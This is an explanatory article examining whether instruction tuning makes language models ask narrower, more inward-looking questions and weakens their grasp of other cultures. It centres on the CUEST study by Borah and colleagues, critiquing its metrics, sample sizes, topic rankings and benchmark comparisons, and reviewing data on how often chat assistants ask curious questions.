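# Whether instruction tuning narrows the questions language models ask and weakens their grasp of other cultures' perspectives

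## The claim and the training methods it concerns

Large language models write text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers also train the versions the public uses, such as ChatGPT and Claude, to act as assistants. They show the models example requests with good responses, then adjust them toward the responses people prefer. People mostly use these assistants to get answers, but the assistants also write questions, for instance when a teacher wants topics for a class discussion or when a request is too vague to act on. Researchers have started to compare those questions with the ones people ask.

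In *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs*, Borah, Jin and Mihalcea (2025) compared questions from people and language models for 18 countries and judged the models' questions blander and more inward-looking. Told to write as someone from the UK, Meta's model Llama-3-8B produced a question about why couples there divorce, whereas a British user of Yahoo! Answers had asked how the world would differ if Britain had won the War of 1812. They write in Appendix B.1 that this difference "likely happens because instruction tuning may reinforce generic question patterns", which leaves models "lacking the perspective-taking needed to ask about other cultures".

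That is a proposed explanation, hedged twice in one sentence, not a result. The study tested only models already trained as assistants, with no untuned model for comparison. The same passage also attributes cultural stereotypes to the predominance of Western text in the models' original training data. Elsewhere, the paper suggests that larger models may do worse because of heavier training on human preferences, which is a different procedure from instruction tuning.

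The explanation bundles together five statements, and researchers can test each of them separately:

1. Models ask narrower questions than people do.
2. The training that turns a model into an assistant causes this.
3. Models take up other cultures' perspectives poorly.
4. The same training causes that.
5. The two failings are connected.

Any of these could be true without the others. A model might write dull questions about family life because most of the text it learned from is dull on the subject, in which case its later training isn't the cause. Borah and colleagues also propose that the habit of asking generic questions leaves a model unable to take other perspectives, which then leads to more generic questions. That order is a little odd, since one could as easily suppose that a model has the ability and rarely uses it.

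### From base model to assistant

Training begins with pretraining, in which developers have a neural network predict each next token in an enormous body of text. A token is a word or a piece of one. They score each prediction with the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.1 if the model gave the right token a 90% chance, and about 4.6 if it gave it a 1% chance. The training program then adjusts the network's parameters slightly to reduce the total loss. The model that results after trillions of tokens is called a *base model*.

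A base model continues text, which is different from answering a request. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request for a tiramisu recipe, to which a model should not respond with a request for a cake recipe, as though extending a list. Pretraining gives equal weight to questions and answers, so the forum posts and exam papers in the data give the model practice in writing questions.

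*Instruction tuning*, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), continues the training on example requests paired with good responses. It sometimes needs very little data. Hewitt and colleagues used 1,030 examples.

*Preference training* usually comes next. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses to the same request and pick the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns from these choices to score responses, and developers adjust the assistant so that its responses score higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. It trains the assistant directly on the compared responses, making the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains. *Generalists vs. Specialists* (2024) describes DPO as one of the most common methods of its kind,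 but quicker to over-optimize than RLHF.

*Post-training* consists of instruction tuning and preference training. People commonly call any finished assistant an "instruction-tuned model", although most, including the Llama-3-8B assistant, have been through both stages. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta fine-tuned its models on example responses, many of them written by models, and then applied DPO. If the assistant's questions are generic, either stage or pretraining could be responsible.

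### What happens to the user's question

Instruction tuning uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, with one change that bears directly on the claim. Let the request consist of tokens $I_1, \dots, I_m$ and the response of tokens $C_1, \dots, C_n$. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log P(C_j \mid I_1, \dots, I_m, C_1, \dots, C_{j-1}).$$

The sum includes only the response. The request appears only to the right of the bar, as context, so the model is not penalized for predicting it badly. Engineers call this masking the prompt. Meta did it for Llama 3, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends it, on the grounds that loss on the prompt wastes training signal and can lead a model to memorize prompts.

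When a user in a training example asks why Spaniards eat dinner so late and the response explains, the model practices giving the explanation but not asking the question. So dull user questions in the training data cannot directly teach a model to write dull questions. Any effect on the questions it writes must be indirect. The same parameters produce both responses and questions, so a change that improves the responses may also alter the questions.

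The exception is when a user asks for questions, such as ten questions about family life. The questions are then the response, and the loss applies to every word of them. Borah and colleagues prompted their models with requests of this form. Bland examples of such questions in the tuning data could therefore directly train a model to write bland questions.

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, show what the alternative looks like. They removed the mask, so that with $x$ standing for the request followed by the response, the loss became

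$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{m+n} \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

leaving out only the fixed markers of the chat format. A model trained this way does learn to write the user's side. With one set of 2,996 examples, the change raised Llama-2-7B's average over 18 language tasks from 46.6 to 49.0. The gains were largest where requests were long and responses short, and Shi and colleagues put them down to less overfitting. They do not propose the method as a replacement for ordinary instruction tuning. Their benchmarks grade answers, so the experiment leaves open whether the models' questions became any richer, but the design is exactly what one would want for finding out.

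However large the indirect effect is, models can clearly still write questions after post-training. *Magpie* (2024) describes a way of collecting training data in which an assistant such as Llama-3-8B receives only the marker that opens a user's turn and then writes the user's query itself.

In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) had the small model Qwen3.5-2B answer a prompt and then write the user's next message. A judging model decided whether that message was a genuine reaction to the answer, which could be a complaint or a correction as well as a question. At first, about 1% of the messages were genuine reactions on one benchmark and 2% on another. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on roughly 5,000 examples of collaborative conversation, with loss on the assistant's turns only, the rates rose to 48% and 46%. The model's accuracy on school mathematics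 fell from 63% to 40%. Still, the rise in genuine reactions is good evidence that training on responses can greatly change what a model writes in the user's role. It fits poorly with the claim in Appendix B.1, though, because here the fine-tuning made the model more responsive to its partner.

Such side effects are also hard to foresee from the data. Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on only poems and found that it began to follow other kinds of instructions. Its responses beat those of a normally tuned model 23% of the time, while the base model's did so 2% of the time. Fine-tuning on chess games produced no such improvement.

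### Default behaviour, steerability and perspective-taking

A model's *default behaviour* is what it does when the prompt specifies no perspective. For example, an assistant asked what to bring to dinner at a friend's house might suggest a bottle of wine. Its *steerability* is how faithfully it adjusts when the prompt does specify a perspective, as when it suggests pastries instead after being told that the friend is an observant Muslim in Cairo. A model with a narrow default can still adjust well to the perspectives it is given.

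Post-training could affect either one. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2026) found that explicitly asking models for a cultural perspective brought their answers closer to those of people from that culture, and helped more than changing the prompt's language. Even so, the answers stayed too close to the models' defaults to represent cultural diversity adequately.

Borah and colleagues ran a small comparison using NormAd, a set of short social situations from 75 countries that a model must judge acceptable or unacceptable. Naming the country raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 63% to 70% but lowered GPT-5's from 59% to 54%. The researchers suggest that heavy instruction tuning makes a model less responsive to cultural cues, but these two models come from different companies and differ in size and training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of tuning. For the question-writing task,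 the researchers used a *persona prompt*, an instruction to answer as a member of a named country. Their finding about inward-looking questions therefore applies to models given that instruction, although they describe it as what models "default to".

"Perspective-taking" is a slippery term as well. It can mean:

- asking about others, as when a Brazilian wants to know how Americans see a war;
- answering as others would, as when a pollster predicts how Egyptians will respond to a survey;
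- inferring what others believe, as when a host realizes that a guest has taken a joke for an insult.

The sentence in Appendix B.1 is about the questions models ask, whereas most cross-cultural research on models, as Borah and colleagues point out, tests their answers. Work on inferring beliefs is even less directly related to that sentence. For example, Ai2, which makes the Olmo models, reports in *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (August 2026) that researchers traced social reasoning to training text rich in dialogue and personal relationships. Confusingly, Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Question Curious?*, use "perspective-taking" for questions that invite a user to consider someone else's viewpoint, whatever that person's culture.

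Evidence about one of these abilities is weak evidence about the others unless someone shows that they rise and fall together. They may even move in opposite directions, because people tend to ask about what they do not know. Someone who could answer a survey exactly as an Egyptian would might have fewer questions about Egypt. Poor answers in an Egyptian persona would therefore not, by themselves, explain a shortage of questions about Egypt.

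### What a decisive test would need

The obvious experiment is to use the same prompts to ask for questions from versions of one model saved before and after each training stage. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists several open model families that make this possible, with separate downloads for the base, instruction-tuned and preference-trained versions. They include OLMo 2 in four sizes, Olmo 3 and Zephyr. The Olmo 3 developers also released the data used in every stage (*Olmo 3*, 2025), so researchers could count how many tuning examples have questions as their response.

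Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, come closest to the right design. They sampled 16 outputs per prompt from each of 13 Olmo 3 versions, with the same sampling settings, on 15 tasks, but none of the tasks was to write questions about a topic. They found that the same sequence of training methods reduced variety at different stages depending on the data, so testing a single family of models would not be enough. They also warn that varied output need not contain varied perspectives. A test of the claim would therefore have to count outward-looking questions, those about another society or comparing several, as well as measure how much the wording varies.

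It is hard to compare base and instruction-tuned models on the same prompts, because a base model has not learned the chat format. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the base version of Qwen3-1.7B produced gibberish when given chat-formatted prompts, and recommends giving the base model a few worked examples in a matching format instead.

*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) measures how well models predict real users' messages. It uses perplexity, which is derived from the cross-entropy loss, and a lower score is better. Given no description of what the user wanted, the Llama-3-8B base model scored 98 and the assistant version 26. This gap does not show that post-training taught the model to write like a user, because the base model proved the better starting point when the researchers trained both versions specifically to write users'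 messages. Familiarity with the chat format may account for part of the assistant's early lead.

With the format controlled, the results would be fairly easy to interpret. If the base model's questions are already inward-looking, pretraining is the more likely source. If they narrow between the base model and the instruction-tuned stage, that supports Borah and colleagues' explanation, and if they narrow later, preference training is the more likely cause. Comparing prompts with and without a named country would separate steerability from default behaviour. To check whether the two failings are connected, the researchers would also have to test how well each version answers as members of other cultures, and see whether those scores fall when the questions narrow.

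*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) notes that comparisons of public checkpoints are observational and do not isolate any one training objective, since the data change along with the method. In Olmo 3, the developers trained the instruction-tuned version from one already fine-tuned on reasoning, rather than directly from the base model. To attribute the effect to instruction tuning, researchers would have to repeat that stage several times from one base model, changing the examples in some runs and, as Shi and colleagues did, applying the loss to the users' questions in others.

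## Questions from people and from models in 18 countries

Borah and colleagues' CUEST (Curiosity Evaluation across Societies) compares questions that people posted on Yahoo! Answers, a public question-and-answer site, with questions that six models wrote in the role of people from the same countries. The researchers scored both sets for style, compared the topics that people and models favored, and counted words that social scientists associate with particular cultures. The claim about instruction tuning rests on a contrast between outward-looking and inward-looking questions, which comes from reading examples rather than from these measurements.

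### How the researchers gathered the questions

The human questions number 4,455 and cover 16 topics, from pets to politics. The UK supplied 570 of them and India 526, but Thailand and Vietnam supplied only 52 each, or about three per topic. Google Translate put the non-English questions into English.

To collect the models' questions, the researchers used a persona prompt that told each model to assume it was from a given country and write ten questions on a topic, based on its "cultural context". That made 160 questions per country and 2,880 per model, and the researchers averaged the results over three runs. The models were GPT-4o and GPT-5 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, Qwen-3-14B from Alibaba, and the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 assistants from Meta.

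Borah and colleagues posted the paper on October 14, 2025, revised it six days later and marked it as under review. A year later, their follow-up, *What Makes a Question Curious?*, still cites it as a preprint, and no one appears to have published a rerun on models released in 2026.

The people and the models had very different tasks. Someone who posted on Yahoo! Answers usually wanted to find something out, air an opinion or start an argument, and chose their own subject. The models had to write ten questions on a fixed topic. In the follow-up, Borah and colleagues note that researchers traditionally use question asking as a proxy for curiosity. That proxy is weakest when someone else has requested the questions. Yahoo! Answers is also only one place where people ask questions. In *Quriosity*, Ceraolo, Kharlapenko and colleagues collected 13,000 natural questions from search engines, exchanges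 between people and conversations with models. Questions typed privately into a search box might look less like a public debate than some of the Yahoo! posts.

### Four measures of style

*Ambiguity* is about words with more than one meaning or grammatical role. For a question $q$ with $n$ content words,

$$\text{Ambiguity}(q) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{w} \mathbf{1}[w \in A] + \sum_{w} \mathbf{1}\big[|\text{POS}(w)| > 1\big]\right),$$

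where $A$ is a fixed list of words with several meanings, such as "bank", and $\text{POS}(w)$ is the set of parts of speech for the word $w$. Each bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 if not. A word can count in both sums, so the maximum is 2.

*Rhetorical devices* is a count of repeated words ($R$), rhetorical questions ($Q$), alliteration ($A$), parallel phrasing ($P$) and markers of analogy such as "as if" ($M$), divided by the number of questions $N$:

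$$\text{Rhetorical devices} = \frac{R + Q + A + P + M}{N}.$$

*Open-endedness* is a yes-or-no score:

$$\text{Open}(q) = \mathbf{1}\big[q \text{ starts with a question word and is not directly answerable}\big].$$

A separate language model decides whether a question is directly answerable, which is meant to exclude questions such as "What is the capital of Cambodia?" Borah and colleagues describe the question words as "what", "why" and "how", but their formal definition lists nine, including "who" and "when".

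*Cohesion* is about how well the sentences of a post hang together. For a post of $m$ sentences, with $m \ge 2$,

$$\text{Cohesion}(q) = \tfrac{1}{3}\big(L + \min(1, T) + S\big).$$

Here $T$ is the number of transition words, such as "however", per sentence. $L$ and $S$ compare each sentence with the next. Let $U$ and $V$ be the sets of content words in two neighboring sentences, and let $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ be lists of numbers representing their meanings. Then

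$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|U \cap V|}{|U \cup V|}, \qquad \text{cosine} = \frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}.$$

The overlap is the share of words the two sentences have in common, and the cosine is close to 1 when they mean similar things. $L$ is the average overlap across all pairs of neighboring sentences in the post, and $S$ is the average cosine.

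In the two British examples, the person asked, "How would the world be different if Britain had won the War of 1812?" Llama-3-8B, writing as someone from the UK, asked, "What are common reasons for couples to divorce in the UK?"

- Ambiguity: Leaving out the date, the person's question has five content words: world, different, Britain, won and war. Two of them can be both noun and verb ("won" is also Korea's currency), so the second sum gives 2/5, or 0.4. The model's five are common, reasons, couples, divorce and UK. Three can be both noun and verb, which gives 0.6. Words on the fixed list would raise either score.
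- Rhetorical devices: Neither question has an obvious one, unless a detector takes the run of w's in the person's question for alliteration.
- Open-endedness: Both start with a question word. If the separate model finds neither directly answerable, both score 1.
- Cohesion: Each is a single sentence, so neither has a defined score.

By these measures, the model's question is slightly more ambiguous than the person's but otherwise about the same. None of the four measures captures that the person's question is counterfactual or that it involves another country. The ambiguity scores are also doubtful, because the published formula, read literally, counts only the parts of speech a word takes within the question itself. A word that occurs once can take only one, so the second sum would be zero for both questions.

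The two-sentence requirement also makes the cohesion results hard to interpret. A user in Singapore asked, "Which is more dangerous? Corona virus or the effect of climate change?" The two sentences share no content words and contain no transition word. If the cosine similarity between their meanings were 0.3, the cohesion score would be (0 + 0 + 0.3)/3, or 0.1. Borah and colleagues do not explain what score a one-sentence question receives. If it receives zero, a group's average depends heavily on how often its members write a second sentence. All of the paper's example questions from Llama are one sentence long.

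### How people and models differed

People's questions scored higher on ambiguity and cohesion, and the models' questions scored higher on open-endedness. The use of rhetorical devices varied by model, and the Llama models were close to people.

The models scored higher than people on open-endedness, which Borah and colleagues describe as a direct marker of curiosity. This counts against calling the models' questions bland, but Borah and colleagues treat any distance from the human score, in either direction, as poor alignment. The models' lead may not mean much, since the measure depends so heavily on a question's first word. A Brazilian user's question about whom to cheer for in a war between the US and Russia scores zero because it begins with "If". A model asked to list questions will naturally begin most of them with "What" or "How".

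The better evidence of narrowness is how little the models' questions changed from one country to the next. The standard deviation across countries, a measure of how far scores typically lie from their average, was 0.0785 for people and 0.029 for models. Squaring each gives the variance, and the ratio of the two variances is the F statistic:

$$F = \left(\frac{0.0785}{0.029}\right)^2 \approx 7.33.$$

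With 18 countries on each side, a ratio above about 2.7 would be unlikely if people and models really varied equally.

Small samples account for part of this. If people in every country asked open-ended questions half the time, samples of the sizes in this study would still produce a standard deviation of about 0.045 between countries by chance. For the models, which wrote 480 questions per country over three runs, the figure is about 0.02. A real difference between people and models remains, but the study's design makes one more likely. The people wrote in different languages and online communities, while the models received the same English prompt 18 times with only the country changed.

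Borah and colleagues also report that the models came closest to people in Western countries (Europe, the US, Canada and Australia) and that the gaps were largest in East Asia. Sample size is a more serious problem here, because the six countries with fewer than 100 human questions (Argentina, China, Indonesia, Mexico, Thailand and Vietnam) are all outside the Western group, whose smallest sample is Germany's 136. A small sample gives a less accurate estimate of how people in a country write, which will on average lie further from a model's score even if the model is equally good everywhere. Differences in sample size could therefore explain some of the Western advantage. The researchers could check this by drawing 52 questions from every country and recalculating the gaps.

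The differences between models look like this:

| Model | Average distance from people in style | Correlation with people's topic rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.27 | −0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.28 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | −0.29 |
| Qwen-3-14B | 0.29 | −0.16 |
| GPT-5 | 0.42 | −0.22 |

On style, five of the six models lie within 0.04 of one another. GPT-5 stands apart and looks the least human in this table, mostly because of its open-endedness and rhetorical devices. It asks more open-ended questions than people do, so its distance from them doesn't necessarily mean its questions are blander.

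### Topics in alphabetical order

To find out which topics people in each country preferred, the researchers ranked the topics by the number of questions on each. They then asked the models, again in the role of someone from that country, to rank the same 16 topics by how interesting people there would find them.

The correlations in the table are Spearman's. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of topic $i$, then

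$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{16(16^2 - 1)}.$$

The rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for exactly reversed ones. Only Llama-3-8B had a positive average correlation. Its rankings agreed most with people's in Argentina, France and Brazil, but correlated negatively with people's in Mexico and the UK. The correlations showed no regional pattern, unlike the style scores.

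All of these correlations are weak. The usual test statistic for 16 topics is $t = \rho\sqrt{14/(1-\rho^2)}$. This gives −1.13 for GPT-4o's correlation of −0.29, which agrees with the researchers' remark that the negative values stay below 1.2 in size. It gives 0.65 for Llama-3-8B's correlation of 0.17, which is far from significant, yet the researchers report a p-value of 0.043. That p-value must come from another test that they do not describe, perhaps one across countries.

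Borah and colleagues print the top few topics in the human rankings for each country. Oddly, the lists for the UK, India, Australia, Canada, Brazil, Italy, the Philippines, Singapore and the US are all in alphabetical order. The UK's list is arts and humanities, beauty and style, and business and finance. India's and Australia's begin with the same three topics and continue with cars and transportation. Canada's is beauty, business, games and pets. Three topics in random order would be alphabetical one time in six, and four topics one time in 24.

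These nine countries are the only ones with more than 300 questions, and none of the other nine lists is in alphabetical order. If the researchers, or whoever compiled the archive, took at most a fixed number of questions per topic, several topics would reach the limit in the countries with more questions, and a computer sorting topics by count might leave the tied ones in alphabetical order. The paper does not mention a limit, so this explanation is a guess.

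If the guess is right, some of the paper's conclusions about human curiosity have no basis. Averaged over all countries, people's supposed favorite topics were arts and humanities, beauty and style, and business and finance, which are the first three of the 16 topics in alphabetical order. The researchers interpret British users' apparent preference for arts over politics as a departure from stereotype, and they attribute the American and Canadian lists to technology-oriented curiosity. They also write that people in Brazil put family and entertainment first, but their own list for Brazil begins with arts, beauty, business and computers.

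The rankings for the other nine countries are of little help because each is based on 52 to 156 questions across 16 topics, so a difference of one or two posts could move a topic several places. The topic correlations are therefore poor evidence for or against the models.

### Textbook cultures and actual people

The third set of measurements uses LIWC, a program that counts words in psychological categories. Borah and colleagues combined these categories into scores for seven contrasts from the social sciences. Four come from Geert Hofstede's work on national cultures: individualism, avoidance of uncertainty, indulgence and long-term orientation. The other three are Shalom Schwartz's distinction between openness to change and conservation, Edward Hall's distinction between cultures that communicate indirectly and those that communicate directly, and the contrast between rote and holistic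 education.

The models' questions were again closer to those of people in Western countries. Llama-3-8B again came closest overall, and GPT-5 was the furthest away. People's own questions matched the national pattern expected from textbooks on only two of the seven contrasts, indulgence and openness. Individualism scores were highest in Mexico and Taiwan, where the theory predicts collectivism. Questions from Germany and France had the highest scores for rote learning, and those from Vietnam and China had the highest for holistic thinking.

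Borah and colleagues suggest that the results don't match the theories because anonymity frees people from social norms and cultures have changed since the theories appeared. Small samples may also contribute, since Mexico's score depends on 54 translated questions. One of the mismatches may not exist. The researchers list Indonesia, Mexico and Argentina as the most indirect and Italy, Germany and France as the most direct. They call this the opposite of what Hall's theory predicts, but it is close to what the theory predicts as they summarize it.

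On individualism, Llama-3-8B's questions followed the textbook pattern, but people's questions did not. This suggests that a model can seem culturally informed by reproducing the standard account of a country, yet still miss what its people are like. Such a model would fail at perspective-taking in the sense of asking as others would. Models can learn these standard accounts from ordinary pretraining text, so the result gives no particular reason to blame later training.

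### The inward and outward questions

The researchers arrived at the finding behind the claim by reading Llama-3-8B's questions alongside people's. In their human examples, people ask about or mention other countries. A Canadian wants the correct term for someone who dislikes the United States, and a user in the Philippines asks why Americans are unpopular in nearly every country. Taiwanese users bring up France, Germany and Canada while discussing Western culture. Llama-3-8B, posing as a German, asks how families handle conflicts; as a French person, how couples celebrate their first anniversary; and as a Taiwanese person, what role education plays in expectations about marriage.

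These examples do sound different, and the researchers fairly describe the model's questions as generic and socially neutral. But the topics differ too. All of the quoted model questions are about families and couples, while most of the human ones are about international politics, history or national reputations. Someone who asks about anniversaries has less reason to mention another country than someone who asks about a war.

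Borah and colleagues also give four pairs of questions on matching topics. On family and relationships, an Argentine user asks, "Do I miss someone with whom I didn't have a relationship?", while Llama-3-8B asks how to balance individual freedom with family responsibilities. A Canadian asks why children no longer play together outdoors, and the model asks how to manage blended families. On society and culture, a French user asks whether "the multiplication of the arts" gives a culture nectar, and the model asks about the role of public holidays in France. The fourth pair matches the Singaporean question about coronavirus and climate change with a request to discuss how globalization affects local traditions.

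The human questions are stranger and more particular, and they sound as though someone wanted to know the answer, which supports the judgment that the model's questions are bland. But none of the four human questions is about another country or compares two countries, and the model's question about globalization comes closest to looking outward. Four pairs can't establish anything about the whole collection, but they show that the contrast in looking outward can disappear when the topic is the same.

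Borah and colleagues do not report what share of people's questions or of Llama-3-8B's were outward-looking, and they leave systematic modeling of the difference to future work. They also made this comparison only for Llama-3-8B, not for the other five models. A count would be simple with the existing data. Coders could label each question as inward- or outward-looking without knowing its source, and researchers could then compare people with each model on each topic.

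Even a clear difference in that count might come from the prompt, which names the country twice and asks for questions based on its cultural context. A model that responds with questions about life in Britain is arguably following the instruction. British users of Yahoo! Answers had no such instruction, and they had little need to ask strangers how British couples behave. A fairer comparison would give British volunteers the same task as the models, writing ten questions about family life that reflect their cultural context. They might well write about divorce in the UK. Alternatively, researchers could ask the models for a question that someone in Britain might post online, without mentioning cultural context.

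CUEST does not establish whether instruction tuning caused the difference. The study included no base model, even in its fine-tuning experiments, which aimed to make Llama-3-8B's questions more like people's, and the six assistants differ in many ways besides their tuning. The results could have been the same whether instruction tuning had narrowed the questions, left them unchanged, or widened them from a still narrower start.

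### Lighter and heavier tuning

Borah and colleagues offer two possible reasons for Llama-3-8B's lead. Its pretraining data may have been better and more diverse. It may also have had "less aggressive RLHF", whereas heavier preference training and safety tuning push larger models toward generic, Western norms.

The researchers did not measure how much preference training any model received, and the style distances do not closely follow model size. Llama-3-70B is nearly nine times as large as Llama-3-8B, but its style is only 0.02 further from people's. Qwen-3-14B is much smaller than Llama-3-70B but slightly further from people. The conjecture also fits poorly with the explanation of the inward-looking questions, because those came from Llama-3-8B, which supposedly had lighter tuning. The researchers would need to show that GPT-5's questions are even more inward-looking, but they did not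 test this.

To support the conjecture, the paper compares Llama-3-8B and GPT-5 on two benchmarks of cultural knowledge. The benchmarks test how well models answer questions, not which questions they ask.

| Benchmark | Model | Country not named | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| NormAd | Llama-3-8B | 63.20% | 70.48% |
| NormAd | GPT-5 | 59.19% | 53.74% |
| CulturalBench | Llama-3-8B | no such version | 64.71% |
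| CulturalBench | GPT-5 | no such version | 48.25% |

Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024) wrote about 2,600 stories for *NormAd* with the help of GPT-4 and labeled each one acceptable, unacceptable or neutral. The stories contain no geographical clues. In one, a dinner guest finishes everything on the plate to show enjoyment. The right label for Egypt is "unacceptable", because guests there should leave a little food as a sign of abundance. Even the best models they tested chose the right label only 51% to 56% of the time when told just the country.

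Borah and colleagues dropped the neutral stories, which Rao and colleagues had found particularly hard for models. That left a yes-or-no test on which random guessing would score about 50%. GPT-5's 53.74% is barely better. The drop of more than five points when the prompt named the country is too large to be chance with so many stories. It could mean that GPT-5 responds badly to cultural cues, as the researchers propose. But a score so close to 50% could also come from a fault in the prompt or in how the researchers extracted the model's answers.

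The results on CulturalBench make a fault more likely. In the benchmark's easy version, a model picks one of four options. In the hard version, it must judge each of the four true or false and get all of them right. *CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tested 29 models on the hard version, where guessing succeeds 6.25% of the time. OpenAI's o1 scored highest, at 61.5%. GPT-4o scored 60.4%, and Llama-3.1-8B, a later release of the small Llama model, scored 36.0%. Larger models generally did better.

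Borah and colleagues report that they used the hard version, but on that version Llama-3-8B's 64.71% would beat every model that Chiu and colleagues tested. Their description of the task, in which a model selects one of four options, matches the easy version. If they used that one, the Llama score is plausible, but GPT-5's is strangely low. On the easy version o1 scored 89.6%, and Chiu and colleagues reached 40.4% without having a language model read the questions, by choosing the option whose numerical representation was closest to that of the country's name. It is hard to believe that GPT-5, a newer model from the same company as o1, would score so little above that. The comparison should not count as evidence about tuning until someone repeats it and publishes the models' raw answers.

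Rao and colleagues provide a better comparison because they varied the preference training within a single family of models. They compared three ways of further training supervised fine-tuned versions of the first Llama model: PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm most associated with RLHF; DPO; and KTO, which learns from responses marked as good or bad. DPO and KTO were marginally better than PPO at 7 billion parameters and clearly better at 30 billion, where KTO was the best of the three. The fine-tuned 30-billion-parameter model did poorly in every cultural region before preference training, but with KTO it was among the strongest models they tested.

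That is evidence against the idea that preference training generally makes models worse at judging other cultures' norms. Some of their other results fit the idea better. The largest Llama models seem to have done worse than their size would suggest when the prompt gave only the country. The gains from size and from better preference training were also greater for English-speaking and European countries than for African and Islamic ones. Preference training might therefore improve a model's grasp of many cultures while helping most with the ones the model already handled best.

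## Questions in recorded conversations and teaching materials

The models in CUEST wrote questions because Borah and colleagues told them to. Assistants also ask questions that nobody requested, as when a user wants help with a speech and the assistant asks who will hear it. In *What Makes a Question Curious?* (October 2026), Borah and colleagues collected such questions from four public sets of conversations and sorted them by purpose. They call one type "model curiosity", a label that implies nothing about a model's state of mind.

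### What counts as a curious question

A curious question, in this scheme, opens up or deepens the subject the user is thinking about. There are six kinds:

- information-gap: "What problem does it solve?"
- causal: "Why did this happen?"
- exploratory: "What else might explain this?"
- reflective: "What assumptions are you making?"
- perspective-taking: "How might they interpret this?"
- counterfactual: "What if the context changed?"

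Other questions help the assistant do its job or keep the conversation going. These include context requests ("What topic should this be about?"), clarifications ("What do you mean by X?"), task management ("What format should I use?") and engagement prompts ("Would you like me to continue?"). The researchers created a separate group for questions that pry into private matters or push the user toward an answer.

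Perspective-taking is the closest of these to the ability that instruction-tuned models supposedly lack, but the researchers developed the scheme mainly for English and did not record whether a question concerned another culture. They also seem to have applied some labels too loosely. In one published example of perspective-taking, a model asked whether education-based meritocracy increases or reduces inequality. In another, a model invited the user to take a position on whether reality is objective. At least as the researchers paraphrase them, neither question asks about a point of view other than the user's.

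### How often assistants ask them

To find the questions, the researchers split each response into sentences and kept those that contained a question mark or a phrase such as "could you". Many of these were not addressed to the user, such as lines in a play or questions in a quiz. The researchers removed the obvious cases with simple rules. They then gave GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, each remaining question along with the full response and the user's previous message. They used it to classify whether the assistant was really asking the user something and, if so, what kind of question it was.

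Three people checked 260 of the questions. They agreed with GPT-5-mini 87% of the time on whether a question was real and 92% of the time on whether it was curious. Only 20 questions went to all three people, who agreed with one another 82% of the time on whether a question was real and 80% on whether it was curious.

| Dataset | Who wrote the assistant's side | Candidate questions | Real questions | Curious questions | Curious share of real questions |
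|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | OpenAI models | 75,543 | 50,989 | 19,755 | 39% |
| ShareGPT | Models | 28,110 | 21,462 | 6,190 | 29% |
| OASST1 | People | 3,704 | 3,116 | 876 | 28% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Models from many developers | 202,552 | 159,918 | 33,938 | 21% |

Borah and colleagues call curious questions rare, reporting that they make up 17% to 28% of all questions. Their counts give 17% to 26%, but those totals include the discarded quiz items and lines of dialogue. Curious questions make up 21% to 39% of the real questions, and the upper end of that range is hard to call rare.

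The totals also depend on an unclear boundary between curious questions and the rest. Information-gap questions are among the most common curious ones, and context requests are among the most common of the rest, but the printed instructions to GPT-5-mini have a single type, "information request", for missing facts or context. Whether such a question counted as curious presumably depended on a separate label for its overall status. Applying that label slightly more strictly or loosely could change the totals considerably.

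Reflective, perspective-taking and counterfactual questions were rarer than the other three kinds across the datasets, including OASST1, where human contributors wrote the assistant's replies. This fits the idea that models seldom ask about other people's viewpoints, but people writing as the assistant apparently don't ask many such questions either.

OASST1 also provides a rough human comparison for the overall rate. Its 28% falls between the models' rates, so it gives no sign that people ask a larger share of curious questions than models do. However, the contributors were imitating an assistant and may have copied how they thought one should sound. They were also answering different requests from the ones the models answered.

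*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) measures how often assistants ask questions at all, which the percentages above do not. It counts clarifications and follow-ups turn by turn in WildChat and Bing Chat, and compares them with MultiWOZ, a set of conversations in which a person played the assistant. Models clarified in 2% of their turns and users in 6%, which the researchers present as a threefold shortfall. But the human assistants in MultiWOZ also clarified in 2% of turns, so the models did no worse than people in the same role.

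Users made 15.6 times as many follow-ups as models did. In MultiWOZ, where both sides were human, users made only 1.7 times as many as assistants. Models instead gave users more than they had asked for in 45% of turns, compared with 5% for human assistants. Shaikh and colleagues count requests such as "Can you make it longer?" as follow-ups, so the ratio doesn't measure curiosity. Still, it suggests that these models usually guessed what a user might want next rather than asking.

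### Differences between models

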